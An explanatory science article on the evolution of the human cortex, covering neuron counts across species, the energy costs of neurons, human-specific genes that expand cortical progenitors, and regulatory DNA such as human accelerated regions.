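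Whales and dolphins are a harder test because researchers disagree about the counts. Stereological studies found 12.8 billion cortical neurons in minke whales and more than 37 billion in pilot whales, over twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure is correct, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain human ability. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted only 3.2 billion in the minke whale, close to the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primates predicts. They attribute the 12.8 billion figure to poor sampling, because the earlier team examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

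Sampling error seems too small to explain a fourfold gap. Random error in a count of 215 is only about 7% if the windows are representative. If the windows fell in dense areas, the estimate would be too high, but the densest block in the new study had less than twice the average density. The fractionator could also have missed neurons, because some types of neuron contain little NeuN. The low count is more consistent with data from related land mammals, but it comes from half the brain of one whale. Settling the dispute would require a study that uses both methods on the same tissue.

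Crows and parrots fit the theory better. A raven's brain weighs about 14 g, but its pallium, the region that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, has about 1.2 billion neurons. That is not far below the number in a rhesus monkey's cortex, although the monkey's brain is more than six times as heavy. Magielse and colleagues cite evidence of causal reasoning in crows and logical reasoning in parrots. A bird can therefore have abilities comparable to a monkey's without a large brain or a mammal-like cortex.

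Variation among people is a problem for any theory based on neuron number alone. In the fractionator study of 43 people, cortical counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. The lowest is slightly below the highest chimpanzee count, yet no chimpanzee has anything like normal human language. The human and chimpanzee counts came from different laboratories, and the two studies of whole human brains show how much results can differ between laboratories. But if the overlap is real, humans must have some other advantage, whether in how their neurons connect, how long they learn or what they learn from their culture.

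### Neanderthals and small-brained hominins

Researchers infer every neuron count for an extinct hominin from braincase volume and the primate scaling rule. Pittella estimates 9 billion cortical neurons for *Australopithecus*, 11 billion for *Homo habilis* and 17 billion for *Homo erectus*. The same method gives 24 billion for modern humans, well above the averages from actual counts, so the comparison between species is more useful than the absolute numbers. By these estimates, *Homo erectus* had about 70% as many cortical neurons as modern humans.

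The average Neanderthal braincase was slightly larger than that of people today. By the primate rule, Neanderthals had about 6% more cortical neurons. If neuron number determined ability, they should have been at least as capable as modern humans. Any large difference in achievement would then need another explanation, such as culture, population size or brain organisation.

*Homo floresiensis*, a small-brained toolmaker, is harder for the theory to explain. The primate rule predicts about 7.8 billion cortical neurons for a brain of its size, slightly fewer than the 8.2 billion it predicts for a chimpanzee. If the species made sophisticated tools with an ape's neuron count, that would suggest that wiring or inherited skills mattered a great deal. But nobody can check whether the rule held for this species, and its neurons may have been packed more densely than the rule predicts.

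### The prefrontal cortex

The number of neurons could matter less than where they are. The prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead, supports planning and the pursuit of long-term goals. It is part of the neocortex, the main part of the cortex. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. By those figures, it grew much more than the rest of the neocortex.

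*No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* reports instead that the prefrontal region held about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. Brodmann measured the region's extent and the later study counted neurons, but that difference alone can hardly explain the conflict. For 30% of the human cortex to hold 8% of its neurons, they would have to be about five times sparser there than elsewhere. Brodmann and the later researchers almost certainly drew the region's boundary in different places.

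Other comparisons suggest a middle position. *Primate prefrontal cortex evolution* compares 19 species of monkeys and apes, using the microscopic structure of the tissue to define the boundaries of the prefrontal cortex. It finds that the prefrontal cortex scales differently on the left and right sides, and describes humans as the extreme of a trend among apes. *A Brain for Speech* concludes that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other areas that combine information, while areas for basic sensation and movement changed less.

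If the prefrontal share rises steadily with brain size across apes, the large human prefrontal cortex can be explained by brain size alone. Even if the share stayed constant at 8% of cortical neurons, humans would have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons and chimpanzees 0.6 billion. The dispute over the share therefore matters less for the absolute number of neurons than for whether selection specifically enlarged this region in humans.

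### Brain size relative to the body

Many biologists have compared brains by their size relative to the body, since larger animals usually have larger brains. The standard measure is the encephalization quotient (EQ):

EQ = actual brain mass ÷ brain mass expected for an animal of that body mass

Herculano-Houzel reports a human EQ of between 7 and 8 when expected brain mass is based on mammals in general, and just over 3 when it is based on monkeys and apes. She argues that EQ is a poor measure of ability. Capuchin monkeys have a much higher EQ than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests, and an analysis of non-human primates found that absolute brain size was the best predictor of performance.

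EQ also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain mass. When Herculano-Houzel's team used a mixed sample of primates that excluded the great apes, the human brain was within 10% of its expected mass. She suggests that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, with unusually large bodies for their brains. A high human EQ therefore need not imply unusual brain tissue, but the threefold difference in absolute brain size remains.

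The relation between brain and body also seems to have changed in the human line. Biologists describe it with a formula:

brain mass = *k* × body mass^*b*

On a graph with logarithmic scales, *b* is the slope of the line. For the cortex of non-primate mammals, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues find a slope of 0.76, so doubling the body adds about 70% to the cortex. Hominin brains grew much faster relative to their bodies. Pittella gives average brain and body weights of 390 g and 54 kg for chimpanzees, and 1,400 g and 70 kg for humans. The human brain is 3.6 times as heavy as the chimpanzee's but the body is only 1.3 times as heavy, so a line between the two species has a slope of about 5.

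Chimpanzees are not human ancestors, so this only illustrates how steep the hominin trend may have been. The slope also becomes extremely large whenever the brain grows and body mass barely changes. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has used the steeper hominin trend in an argument about AI progress, but the trend shows only that brain growth outpaced body growth, not that the brain began to work differently.

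### The energy cost of neurons

If more neurons were useful and primates could add them without taking up much space, the growth reading needs an explanation for why other apes did not evolve larger brains. Energy is a likely reason. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) cites an estimate that each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. At 6 kilocalories per billion, a human's 86 billion neurons need about 520 kilocalories a day, while a gorilla's 30 billion need about 180.

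In Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, Herculano-Houzel argues that a gorilla could not find enough food to support a human-sized brain. It already spends at least eight hours a day foraging and eating, and the larger brain would add another hour and a half. An ape with a smaller body could support more neurons because its body would use less energy. In her view, humans escaped the limit by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and raises the energy it yields.

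The timing suggests that cooking did not start the expansion. *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* dates the first use of fire by *Homo erectus* to about 1.5 million years ago, but the Dmanisi hominins already had 640 ml brains hundreds of thousands of years earlier. Cooking could still have supported the later, larger increase. Judaš and colleagues also point to meat and to food sharing with mothers and children, whose needs are especially high because a newborn's brain uses more than 80% of the body's resting energy. Better food could sustain more neurons, but producing them required changes in the progenitor cells of the fetal brain.

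## Genes that enlarge the cortex

Lancaster estimates that humans have about 8 billion more cortical neurons than other great apes. A human fetus makes its cortical neurons in roughly 112 days, so the difference amounts to almost 3 million extra neurons an hour. Because ape species probably differ little in how fast their progenitor cells divide, Lancaster infers that humans have more progenitors and make neurons for longer.

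Several genes found only in humans increase the number of progenitors in experiments. Their importance in human evolution is harder to establish, partly because some healthy people lack them.

### How the cortex makes neurons

The cortex begins as a sheet of neuroepithelial cells around a fluid-filled cavity. At first these cells divide symmetrically, each producing two cells like itself, and the sheet grows. They then turn into apical radial glia, which stay in contact with the surface of the cavity. Biologists call both types apical progenitors.

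Apical radial glia increasingly divide asymmetrically. One daughter cell stays at the surface as a radial glial cell, while the other moves outwards and becomes a basal progenitor. Basal progenitors make most of the cortex's neurons, and there are two types:

- An intermediate progenitor typically splits into two neurons, which uses it up.
- A basal radial glial cell typically produces one neuron and one new basal radial glial cell, so it can go on making neurons.

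Both types can also multiply first by dividing into two progenitors. Basal radial glia are scarce in mice but plentiful in primates, so researchers are especially interested in genes that increase their number.

The angle at which an apical progenitor divides affects what it produces, as Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) explain in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*. If the plane of division is perpendicular to the surface, both daughters stay attached to it and remain apical progenitors, but if the plane is tilted or parallel, one or both detach.

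The cortex produces its deep-layer neurons first and its upper-layer neurons later, when most new neurons come from basal progenitors. Extra basal progenitors therefore mainly thicken the upper layers, while extra apical progenitors at the start add neurons to every layer and enlarge the surface of the cortex.

### The arithmetic of extra divisions

A simplified formula shows how the effect of an extra round depends on the type of division:

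neurons = *F* × 2^*s* × *a* × *b*

Here *F* is the number of cells at the start and *s* is the number of symmetric rounds of division. Each resulting apical progenitor then divides asymmetrically *a* times, producing one basal progenitor each time, and each basal progenitor produces *b* neurons. The table starts from invented values of 1,000 cells, 10 symmetric rounds, 20 asymmetric rounds and two neurons per basal progenitor.

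| Change | Neurons | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 million | 1 |
| One extra symmetric round | 82 million | 2 times |
| Two extra symmetric rounds | 164 million | 4 times |
| One extra asymmetric round | 43 million | 1.05 times |
| Each basal progenitor doubles once before making neurons | 82 million | 2 times |

If humans have 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, about 1.1 extra rounds of symmetric division would account for the whole difference. Uncertainty in human neuron counts puts the ratio between 1.4 and 2.8, which corresponds to 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues, 2022) cites a cell cycle of about two days for apical progenitors in chimpanzee organoids. At that rate, delaying the start of neuron production by little more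 than two days would be enough, if the extra cells survived and behaved normally.

Organoids provide some evidence of such a delay. Lancaster reports that human organoids grow a larger neuroepithelium than chimpanzee or gorilla organoids because their cells are slower to turn into radial glia. Altering the activity of the gene *ZEB2* reproduced this difference. A larger neuroepithelium would also explain why the human cortex has more of the repeating circuits found in the ape cortex but the same proportions of layers.

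A gene need not add a whole round of division to have a large effect. Suppose that a share *p* of apical progenitors produce two apical progenitors when they divide, a share *q* produce none, and the rest produce one. In each round, the pool of apical progenitors grows by a factor of:

1 + *p* − *q*

If *q* is zero, one cell becomes 58 after ten rounds when *p* is 50%, and 110 when *p* is 60%. Changing the outcome of one division in ten can therefore nearly double the pool.

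### ARHGAP11B

*ARHGAP11B* arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene, *ARHGAP11A*. *Human-specific gene ARHGAP11B promotes basal progenitor amplification and neocortex expansion* (Florio, Albert and colleagues, 2015) identified 56 genes that are active in human radial glia and have no counterpart in mice. Of these, *ARHGAP11B* was the most specific to radial glia.

According to the review *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*, a single DNA letter in the partial copy later mutated, which changed how cells process the gene's message and gave the protein a new ending. Only this modified version increases basal progenitors. The protein works in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, and makes progenitors rely more on the amino acid glutamine.

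Researchers have tested ARHGAP11B in three kinds of animal. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification* reports that in mouse embryos, the gene caused apical progenitors to detach and to divide into two basal progenitors. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that the normally smooth mouse cortex folded in half of the cases. Ferrets already have a folded cortex and more basal radial glia than mice. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that the gene further increased the number of these cells, prolonged the production of neurons and added neurons to the upper layers.

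The most realistic of these early tests used marmosets, small monkeys with a nearly smooth cortex. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex*, Heide, Haffner and colleagues (2020) inserted the gene with its human promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches it on. The fetuses' cortex grew larger and began to fold. Lancaster calls the increase in size subtle and points out that inserting extra copies of a gene does not reproduce the change that happened in human evolution. Editing the corresponding stretch of the animal's own DNA would match that change more closely.

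Fischer and colleagues tested *ARHGAP11B* in organoids from chimpanzees, the closest living relatives of humans. They injected the organoids with DNA carrying *ARHGAP11B* and a gene for a green marker, used an electric pulse to get the DNA into apical progenitors, and counted the marked descendants of those cells. After two days, the share of marked cells that were basal progenitors had doubled, a rise of about 10 percentage points. After ten days, the share of basal radial glia in the zone outside the apical layer had tripled.

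The treated organoids made fewer neurons at first, because their progenitors were producing more progenitors. By day 15, they had a larger share of upper-layer neurons than the controls, though this comparison involved only four treated organoids and six controls.

The team also blocked the protein's action in human organoids, which cut basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level. In human organoids lacking both *ARHGAP11A* and *ARHGAP11B*, the researchers then restored one gene at a time. Basal radial glia were scarcer when *ARHGAP11B* was missing, but not when only *ARHGAP11A* was missing. Fischer's team concludes that *ARHGAP11B* is necessary and sufficient for human levels of basal progenitors.

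The claim that the gene is necessary is hard to reconcile with evidence from living people. Lancaster searched a database of 76,215 genomes from healthy individuals and found several with no working copy of *ARHGAP11B*. A related copy can compensate for the loss of some duplicated genes, but Fischer's experiment suggests that *ARHGAP11A* cannot replace *ARHGAP11B* in making basal radial glia. The effect seen in organoids may shrink over months of normal development, or these people may have slightly smaller cortices, which a genome database would not show.

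*ARHGAP11B* mainly adds neurons to the upper layers of the cortex, but those layers don't make up a larger share of the cortex in humans than in other apes. Lancaster therefore considers the gene's role in the specifically human expansion unclear.

### NOTCH2NL and its copies in other apes

Notch is a receptor on the surface of cells, and in the fetal cortex its signal keeps a cell dividing as a progenitor. The protein Delta activates Notch on neighbouring cells but can block it on its own cell. The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of the receptor gene *NOTCH2*. Their proteins interfere with this blocking, so Notch stays more active and the cell takes longer to turn into a neuron.

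Humans have three working *NOTCH2NL* genes, *NOTCH2NLA*, *NOTCH2NLB* and *NOTCH2NLC*. Lancaster describes experiments in which extra *NOTCH2NL* increased the number of progenitors in mice and in human cells. When researchers removed two of the genes from human organoids, cells turned into neurons too early.

Evidence from patients also suggests that the number of copies matters. The three genes lie in a region of chromosome 1 called 1q21, where some people are born with a deletion or a duplication. Among people with a deletion, 72% have an unusually small head, and among those with a duplication, 42% have an unusually large one. But the region contains many other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not explain the whole effect.

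The *NOTCH2NL* genes, which are partial copies of *NOTCH2*, appear to have multiplied separately in gorillas, in the line of chimpanzees and bonobos, and in humans. In *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026) found 26 *NOTCH2NL*-like copies in the genomes of other apes. They used new methods that read long stretches of DNA, which let them tell nearly identical copies apart. In the simplest account, the duplication happened only in an ancestor of humans, and as recently as 2024 Lancaster described other apes as having a single non-functional version.

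Only the human copies seem able to make a stable protein. Real and colleagues attribute this mostly to a deletion of four DNA letters near the end of the gene, which is absent from the other apes' copies. Duplication was therefore common among the apes, and a much smaller change gave the human copies their function. *ARHGAP11B* similarly began as a partial copy and gained its present effect from a later mutation.

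Real's team estimates that the human group of copies emerged about 4.9 million years ago and began to split into the present versions about 3 million years ago (range 2.2 to 3.7 million). In *Duplicate, diversify, repeat*, Egyes and Gokhman (2026) note that the later date roughly matches the first increases in hominin brain size. They also warn that similar copies sometimes overwrite one another (gene conversion), which makes the copies look younger than they are and can make duplications that two species inherited from a common ancestor look independent.

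Gene conversion is still changing the *NOTCH2NL* family in living people. Real and colleagues examined 69 human genome copies, each inherited from one parent. All of them had *NOTCH2NLA*, but a third lacked *NOTCH2NLB* because *NOTCH2NLA* had overwritten it. If such genome copies combined at random, about one person in nine would have no *NOTCH2NLB*. The sample is small and more than half African, so the true figure could differ considerably. Lancaster's database search similarly found that some healthy people lack *NOTCH2NLB* or *NOTCH2NLC*, but found nobody who lacked *NOTCH2NLA*. The family may well be essential to the human cortex, even though *NOTCH2NLB* seems not to be.

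### NBPF14 and the balance between progenitors

Eşiyok and colleagues think that *NOTCH2NLB* could not have enlarged the cortex by itself. It increases the number of apical progenitors, but a larger cortex also needs more basal progenitors, which make most of the neurons. The neighbouring gene *NBPF14*, also human-specific, may increase their number.

To test this, the team injected messenger RNA from one or both genes into single apical progenitors in mouse brain tissue, and separately added the genes to chimpanzee organoids. *NBPF14* made more cells detach from the surface. In mouse tissue, 43% of the injected cells and their descendants still touched the surface after 24 hours, compared with 66% of controls. The table shows how the number of progenitors changed relative to controls.

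| | NOTCH2NLB | NBPF14 | Both genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apical progenitors, mouse | no significant change | fewer | no change |
| Apical progenitors, chimpanzee organoid | more | no change | no change |
| Basal progenitors, mouse | no change | more | more |
| Basal progenitors, chimpanzee organoid | no change | more | more |

These effects probably depend on the angle at which progenitors divide. In the organoids, 83% of dividing apical progenitors with *NOTCH2NLB* split perpendicular to the surface, compared with 9% of those with *NBPF14*. More than half of the cells with *NBPF14* split at a tilt, but none of the control cells did. These percentages come from only nine to twelve cells per group, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

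*NOTCH2NLB* raises *p* in the growth formula. *NBPF14* raises the share of divisions in which a daughter cell leaves the pool of apical progenitors, so on its own it would eventually use up that pool. Together, the two genes could produce more basal progenitors without reducing the number of apical ones.

The evidence that the two genes work together is weaker in organoids than in mice. *NBPF14* alone nearly doubled the share of basal radial glia among marked cells outside the apical zone, but when both genes were added, the share stayed at the control level. The number of basal radial glia could still have risen along with the total number of basal progenitors.

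The evidence that *NOTCH2NLB* would not enlarge the cortex by itself is also limited, because the experiments followed cells for only 48 hours in mouse tissue and at most eight days in organoids. A larger pool of apical progenitors might have produced more neurons later, as the arithmetic of cell division predicts. Many people may also have *NBPF14* without *NOTCH2NLB*. If so, either *NBPF14* can work with another version of the gene, or lacking *NOTCH2NLB* has little effect.

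Some genes that chimpanzees share with humans also increase progenitors. *TBC1D3* and *CROCCP2* arose during the evolution of apes, and Lancaster reports that both increase basal radial glia when researchers activate them in the mouse cortex. They may help to explain why apes have larger brains than most monkeys, but their presence alone cannot explain why humans differ from chimpanzees. An increase in progenitors in mice is therefore not enough to show that a gene contributed to the specifically human expansion.

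### TKTL1 and the Neanderthals

Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of modern humans, but the two species could have differed in how many neurons they made and where. The gene *TKTL1* became the best-known candidate for causing such a difference. In most living people, its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid, with arginine in place of lysine.

In *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans*, Pinson, Xing and colleagues (2022) tested the modern human and Neanderthal versions of the gene in mice and ferrets. Only the modern human version increased basal radial glia. They also removed the gene from human fetal tissue and edited it in organoids. Wieland Huttner, who supervised the work, says in MPI-CBG's *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals* that the findings imply modern humans produce more neurons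 in the fetal neocortex, especially in the frontal lobe. He calls it "tempting to speculate" that this improved their cognition.

Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (*Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, 2023) objected that some modern humans have the supposed Neanderthal version of TKTL1, and disputed that the gene's two versions cause brain differences. Pinson, Maricic and colleagues replied (*Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, 2023) that these carriers were already known and had no obvious unusual traits. They maintained that the modern human version increases neuron production in the fetus, but called its effect on the adult brain "another question". This is much narrower than claiming an advantage in behaviour, which would depend on the brain after birth.

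In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz and colleagues (2025) looked directly at carriers of older protein variants, searching the DNA of more than 450,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health database. They could test 37 protein changes that researchers had thought universal in modern humans, and they found people with the older version for 17 of them.

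*Biobanking Opens New Windows Into Human Evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) reports 62 carriers of the older version of *TKTL1*, 16 of them male. The gene is on the X chromosome, and males have only one, so these men had no modern version. Brain scans of some carriers showed no extreme differences in the frontal lobes, and a substantial proportion of carriers had a college or university degree. The sample is too small to rule out moderate effects, but the findings make it unlikely that *TKTL1* alone accounts for a large cognitive difference between modern humans and Neanderthals.

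### From more neurons to better cognition

Most of these experiments end before birth or use organoids, so they can measure progenitors, neurons and folding but not intelligence. *ARHGAP11B* is an exception. In *Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion*, Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues bred mice with the gene active at a natural level. The mice had a larger neocortex and more upper-layer neurons, and both differences lasted into adulthood.

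The team gave the mice four tests of learning and memory. Max Planck Society's *Human-specific gene makes mice smarter* (2021) describes one in which only one corner of the cage had water, and that corner changed every day. Mice with *ARHGAP11B* made fewer mistakes than ordinary mice. In a separate test, they spent longer in the brightly lit centre of an arena, which suggests that they were less anxious.

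Huttner thinks the better memory flexibility most likely reflects improved cognition. The result gives some support to the idea that growth improves ability, since a gene that increases neurons also improved performance on a task. But lower anxiety could have changed how the mice explored the cage, and the gene might affect behaviour independently of brain size. Comparing these mice with others whose cortex was enlarged by a different method would help to distinguish these explanations. Even if the larger cortex explains the improvement, finding a moving water source is a much simpler task than language or causal reasoning.

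A larger brain is also not always an advantage in people. Duplications in 1q21 often enlarge the head, but Eşiyok and colleagues describe the syndrome caused by duplications and deletions there as a neurodevelopmental disorder linked to autism and schizophrenia. These duplications affect many genes at once, so they are a poor model of gradual evolution, but they show that extra growth helps only if the rest of development can accommodate it.

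## How much of the genome differs, and the role of regulatory DNA

The duplicated genes that enlarge the cortex are only a few of the millions of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. Published figures for the share of the genome that differs range from about 1% to 15%, mostly because researchers count different things. It is harder to determine how many of the differences affect the brain.

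### Why "99% identical" and "85% identical" can both be correct

DNA is a string written in four chemical letters, and the human and chimpanzee genomes are each about 3 billion letters long. To compare them, researchers align stretches that descend from the same ancestral stretch and count the letters that differ. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reports that 1.23% of 2.4 billion aligned letters differed. Its full catalogue contains about 35 million such differences. Some of these vary among humans or among chimpanzees, so the fixed difference between the species is about 1.06% or less.

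A count of single-letter differences leaves out insertions and deletions, where one species has DNA that the other lacks. The consortium found about 5 million of these. Almost half involve one letter, but a few are very long. In total, the insertions and deletions cover about 90 million letters, or 3% of the genome.

*Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* (Varki and Altheide) combines both kinds of difference. *MUMmer4* describes a later alignment that covered more DNA and may have counted more small gaps. *Human-Chimp Gene Gap Widens from Tally of Duplicate Genes* (Minkel) reports a comparison of how many copies of each gene the species have. *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) explains the figure from the complete ape genomes.

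| What researchers count | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters in 2.4 billion aligned letters | 1.23% | Chimpanzee consortium |
| Letters in 2.78 billion aligned letters | 1.93% | *MUMmer4* |
| Single letters plus insertions and deletions | about 4% | Varki and Altheide |
| Genes, including extra copies | 6% | Minkel |
| All DNA without a letter-by-letter match | about 15% | The Panda's Thumb |

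The last figure comes from Yoo and colleagues, who sequenced repetitive regions that earlier ape genomes had left out. Depending on the species, 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match.

Of every 1,000 letters of human DNA, about 850 have a direct counterpart in the chimpanzee genome. About 10 of those differ, leaving 840 matches. The genomes are therefore 98.8% identical where they align (840 ÷ 850), but only 84% of all the human letters have an identical counterpart (840 ÷ 1,000).

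The lower percentage is a poor measure of how many mutations occurred, because an insertion of 1,000 letters counts as 1,000 differences but is one mutation (the biology blog Sandwalk, 2025). Yoo's group also attributes part of the mismatch to the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* reports that chimpanzees differ from one another by up to 9% by this method. By the single-letter method, two people differ by only about 0.1%.

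### How many differences could affect the brain

About 40 million mutations separate the species, if each insertion or deletion counts as one. If roughly half occurred on each line, the human line had about 20 million. The consortium attributes most of the differences to genetic drift, in which chance alone makes a variant more or less common over the generations. Drift can spread a harmless mutation to a whole species.

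NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimated that as many as 3 million of the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes may lie in genes or other functional DNA. Up to 1.5 million of those changes would have occurred in the human lineage. In an earlier proposal, written before the chimpanzee genome was sequenced, NHGRI suggested that fewer than 1 million differences lay in the 3% of the genome most likely to matter. The number that affected the brain must be smaller than either estimate, because many changes in functional DNA have no effect and much of that DNA serves other organs.

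Protein changes alone provide thousands of candidates. The consortium compared 13,454 genes and found that 29% make identical proteins in the two species. A typical protein differs by two amino acids, the units that make up proteins, with one change on each species' line. The human line therefore has something like 10,000 protein changes in these genes. That number is tiny compared with the genome's 3 billion letters, but far too large to test each change in animals.

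### King and Wilson's argument for regulation

Before whole genomes could be sequenced, King and Wilson argued in *Evolution at two levels in humans and chimpanzees* (1975) that protein differences were too small to explain the differences between the species. They compared proteins from 44 genes using electrophoresis, which separates proteins by how they move through a gel in an electric field (Memorial University, *Apes and Humans are 99% similar*, 2012). According to The Scientist, this and their other methods all indicated a similarity of about 98.7%. Humans and chimpanzees look and live much less alike than species with such similar molecules usually do.

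King and Wilson suggested that the important changes were in how genes are regulated. According to a textbook summary from Macmillan, the reasoning was that a small change in a control region that switches a gene on or off might have major consequences for the whole organism.

This is an argument by elimination, but similarity between proteins does not rule out important protein changes, such as the one caused by the single-letter mutation in *ARHGAP11B*. Comparing shared proteins also misses new copies of genes.

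Later work supports a large role for regulation. The geneticist Katie Pollard told Live Science that most differences between the genomes lie in DNA that does not code for proteins. This alone is weak evidence, because such DNA makes up about 98% of the genome, so most random mutations would fall there anyway.

Studies that look for signs of natural selection are a better test. The Scientist describes one, led by Cornell University researchers, in which roughly half of the selected changes lay between genes. Another third lay in introns, the parts of a gene that a cell cuts out before making a protein. This leaves at most a sixth for protein-coding DNA. But that DNA is such a small part of the genome that a change there may still have been much more likely to matter than a change elsewhere.

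Technology Networks' *Genetic Switches Play Big Role in Human Evolution* describes another study that found a more even split, with about as many adaptations in the sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA as in the genes themselves. These sites are only one kind of regulatory DNA, so the two studies are compatible. King and Wilson were right that regulation mattered a great deal, but protein changes also contributed.

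### How researchers find accelerated regions

Since testing every regulatory change is impractical, researchers need a way to choose promising ones. A human accelerated region (HAR) is a DNA sequence that hardly changed over much of vertebrate evolution and then changed unusually fast in the human line. The search has three steps:

1. Align the genomes of many species and pick out stretches that stayed almost the same. Natural selection probably removed mutations there, which implies that the stretches do something useful.
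2. Use the rate of change in other species to calculate how many changes to expect in humans.
3. Keep the stretches where humans have significantly more changes than expected.

*The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease* gives typical numbers. An average HAR has about 1.7 human-specific changes per 100 letters, while chimpanzees have about 0.2 in the same stretch. At the chimpanzee rate, a stretch of 260 letters would have an expected number of changes, λ, of 0.52. If changes occur independently, the chance of *k* or more is:

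P = 1 − e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2! + … + λ^(*k*−1) ÷ (*k* − 1)!)

The chance of five or more changes in a given conserved stretch is about 1 in 5,000. A search of 100,000 stretches would find about 20 with that many changes by luck, so researchers have to use a stricter threshold than they would for a single stretch.

*An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 known human accelerated regions (HARs), 96% of them in non-coding DNA. At the average rate, they contain about 13,000 human-specific changes in total, less than 0.1% of the changes on the human lineage.

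Because the search starts from conserved DNA, it can find old elements that changed but not new ones that arose from DNA with no earlier function. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved*, dropped the conservation requirement and looked for the fastest-changing stretches of DNA, those with at least 29 changes in a window of 500 letters. They found 1,596 regions, covering 0.05% of the genome.

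Yoo's group had earlier found 3,268 such regions, but it relied on a single human genome and so counted some variation among living people as differences between species. Luo's group used eight human genome copies. None came from African populations, which have much of the world's genetic diversity, so some of these errors may remain.

The same method also found fast-changing regions in other apes, with 2,517 in chimpanzees and 2,403 in bonobos. The team had fewer genomes for those species, so these counts are not strictly comparable with the human count, but they give no sign that the human genome as a whole changed unusually fast.

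### Testing what the regions do

Many HARs seem to be enhancers, regulatory DNA that increases a gene's activity, sometimes from far away. In *Many human accelerated regions are developmental enhancers*, Capra, Erwin and colleagues (2013) looked for enhancers using the sites where regulatory proteins attach and chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA.

A reporter assay tests this directly. Researchers attach the sequence to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, put both into cells, and see how active the gene becomes. Testing both the human and chimpanzee versions also shows whether the human changes affect the gene's activity.

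An enhancer can act on a gene other than the nearest one, because DNA folds inside the nucleus and brings distant stretches together. Chromatin contact maps record which stretches touch. *Human evolved regulatory elements modulate genes involved in cortical expansion* linked 1,028 HARs to 1,648 possible target genes, using contact maps from the human fetal cortex and the positions of HARs that lie inside genes. Only 26.3% of the genes in contact with a HAR were the ones nearest to it. The maps came from human tissue, so they do not show whether the same stretches touch in chimpanzees. Egyes and Gokhman note that HARs tend to occur where DNA folding has changed, which suggests that some HARs acquired new target genes.

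Contact alone does not prove that an element controls a gene, but researchers can test whether it does by editing the element in an animal or in cells. *An ancient enhancer* describes an experiment in which a team replaced the mouse version of an element called HAR2 with the human one. This changed the activity of the gene *Gbx2* in a way that suggested a role in the evolution of limbs.

### HAR1 and HARE5

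HAR1 is one of the exceptions that are not known to be enhancers. It lies where two genes overlap, both of which are copied into RNA but make no protein. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* reports that one of these genes is active in the human neocortex from 7 to 19 weeks of development, in Cajal–Retzius cells, which help guide new neurons into their layers. The human mutations changed how the RNA folds, but the gene has the same pattern of activity in other higher primates. *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia* describes the functions of both genes as still unknown, so HAR1 is an example of rapid change with no demonstrated effect on the brain.

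The evidence for HARE5 is stronger. This enhancer is about 1,200 letters long and acts on *FZD8*, a gene for a receptor in the Wnt signalling system, which helps control cell division. According to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, Boyd and colleagues found HARE5 by comparing nearly 2,700 HARs with regions that carried the chemical marks of enhancers in developing brain cells.

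The number of mutations alone would not have singled out HARE5 as important. The whole enhancer gained 10 mutations on the human line and 6 on the chimpanzee line. If each of the 16 mutations were equally likely to occur on either line, the human line would have at least 10 of them 23% of the time.

The two versions differed much more clearly in their activity. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes how Boyd's team put each version into mice with a reporter gene. The human version switched the gene on earlier and more strongly in the developing cortex. The team then used each version to control an added copy of the mouse *Fzd8* gene. With the human version, progenitor cells divided faster and the neocortex grew larger than with the chimpanzee version.

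A modest increase in the speed of cell division could greatly increase the number of progenitors. If each division took 10% less time, progenitors would complete about 11 rounds in the time of 10, and one extra round of symmetric division doubles their number. But Lancaster infers that ape species probably differ little in how fast their progenitors divide, so the effect may have been smaller in human evolution than it is in mice.

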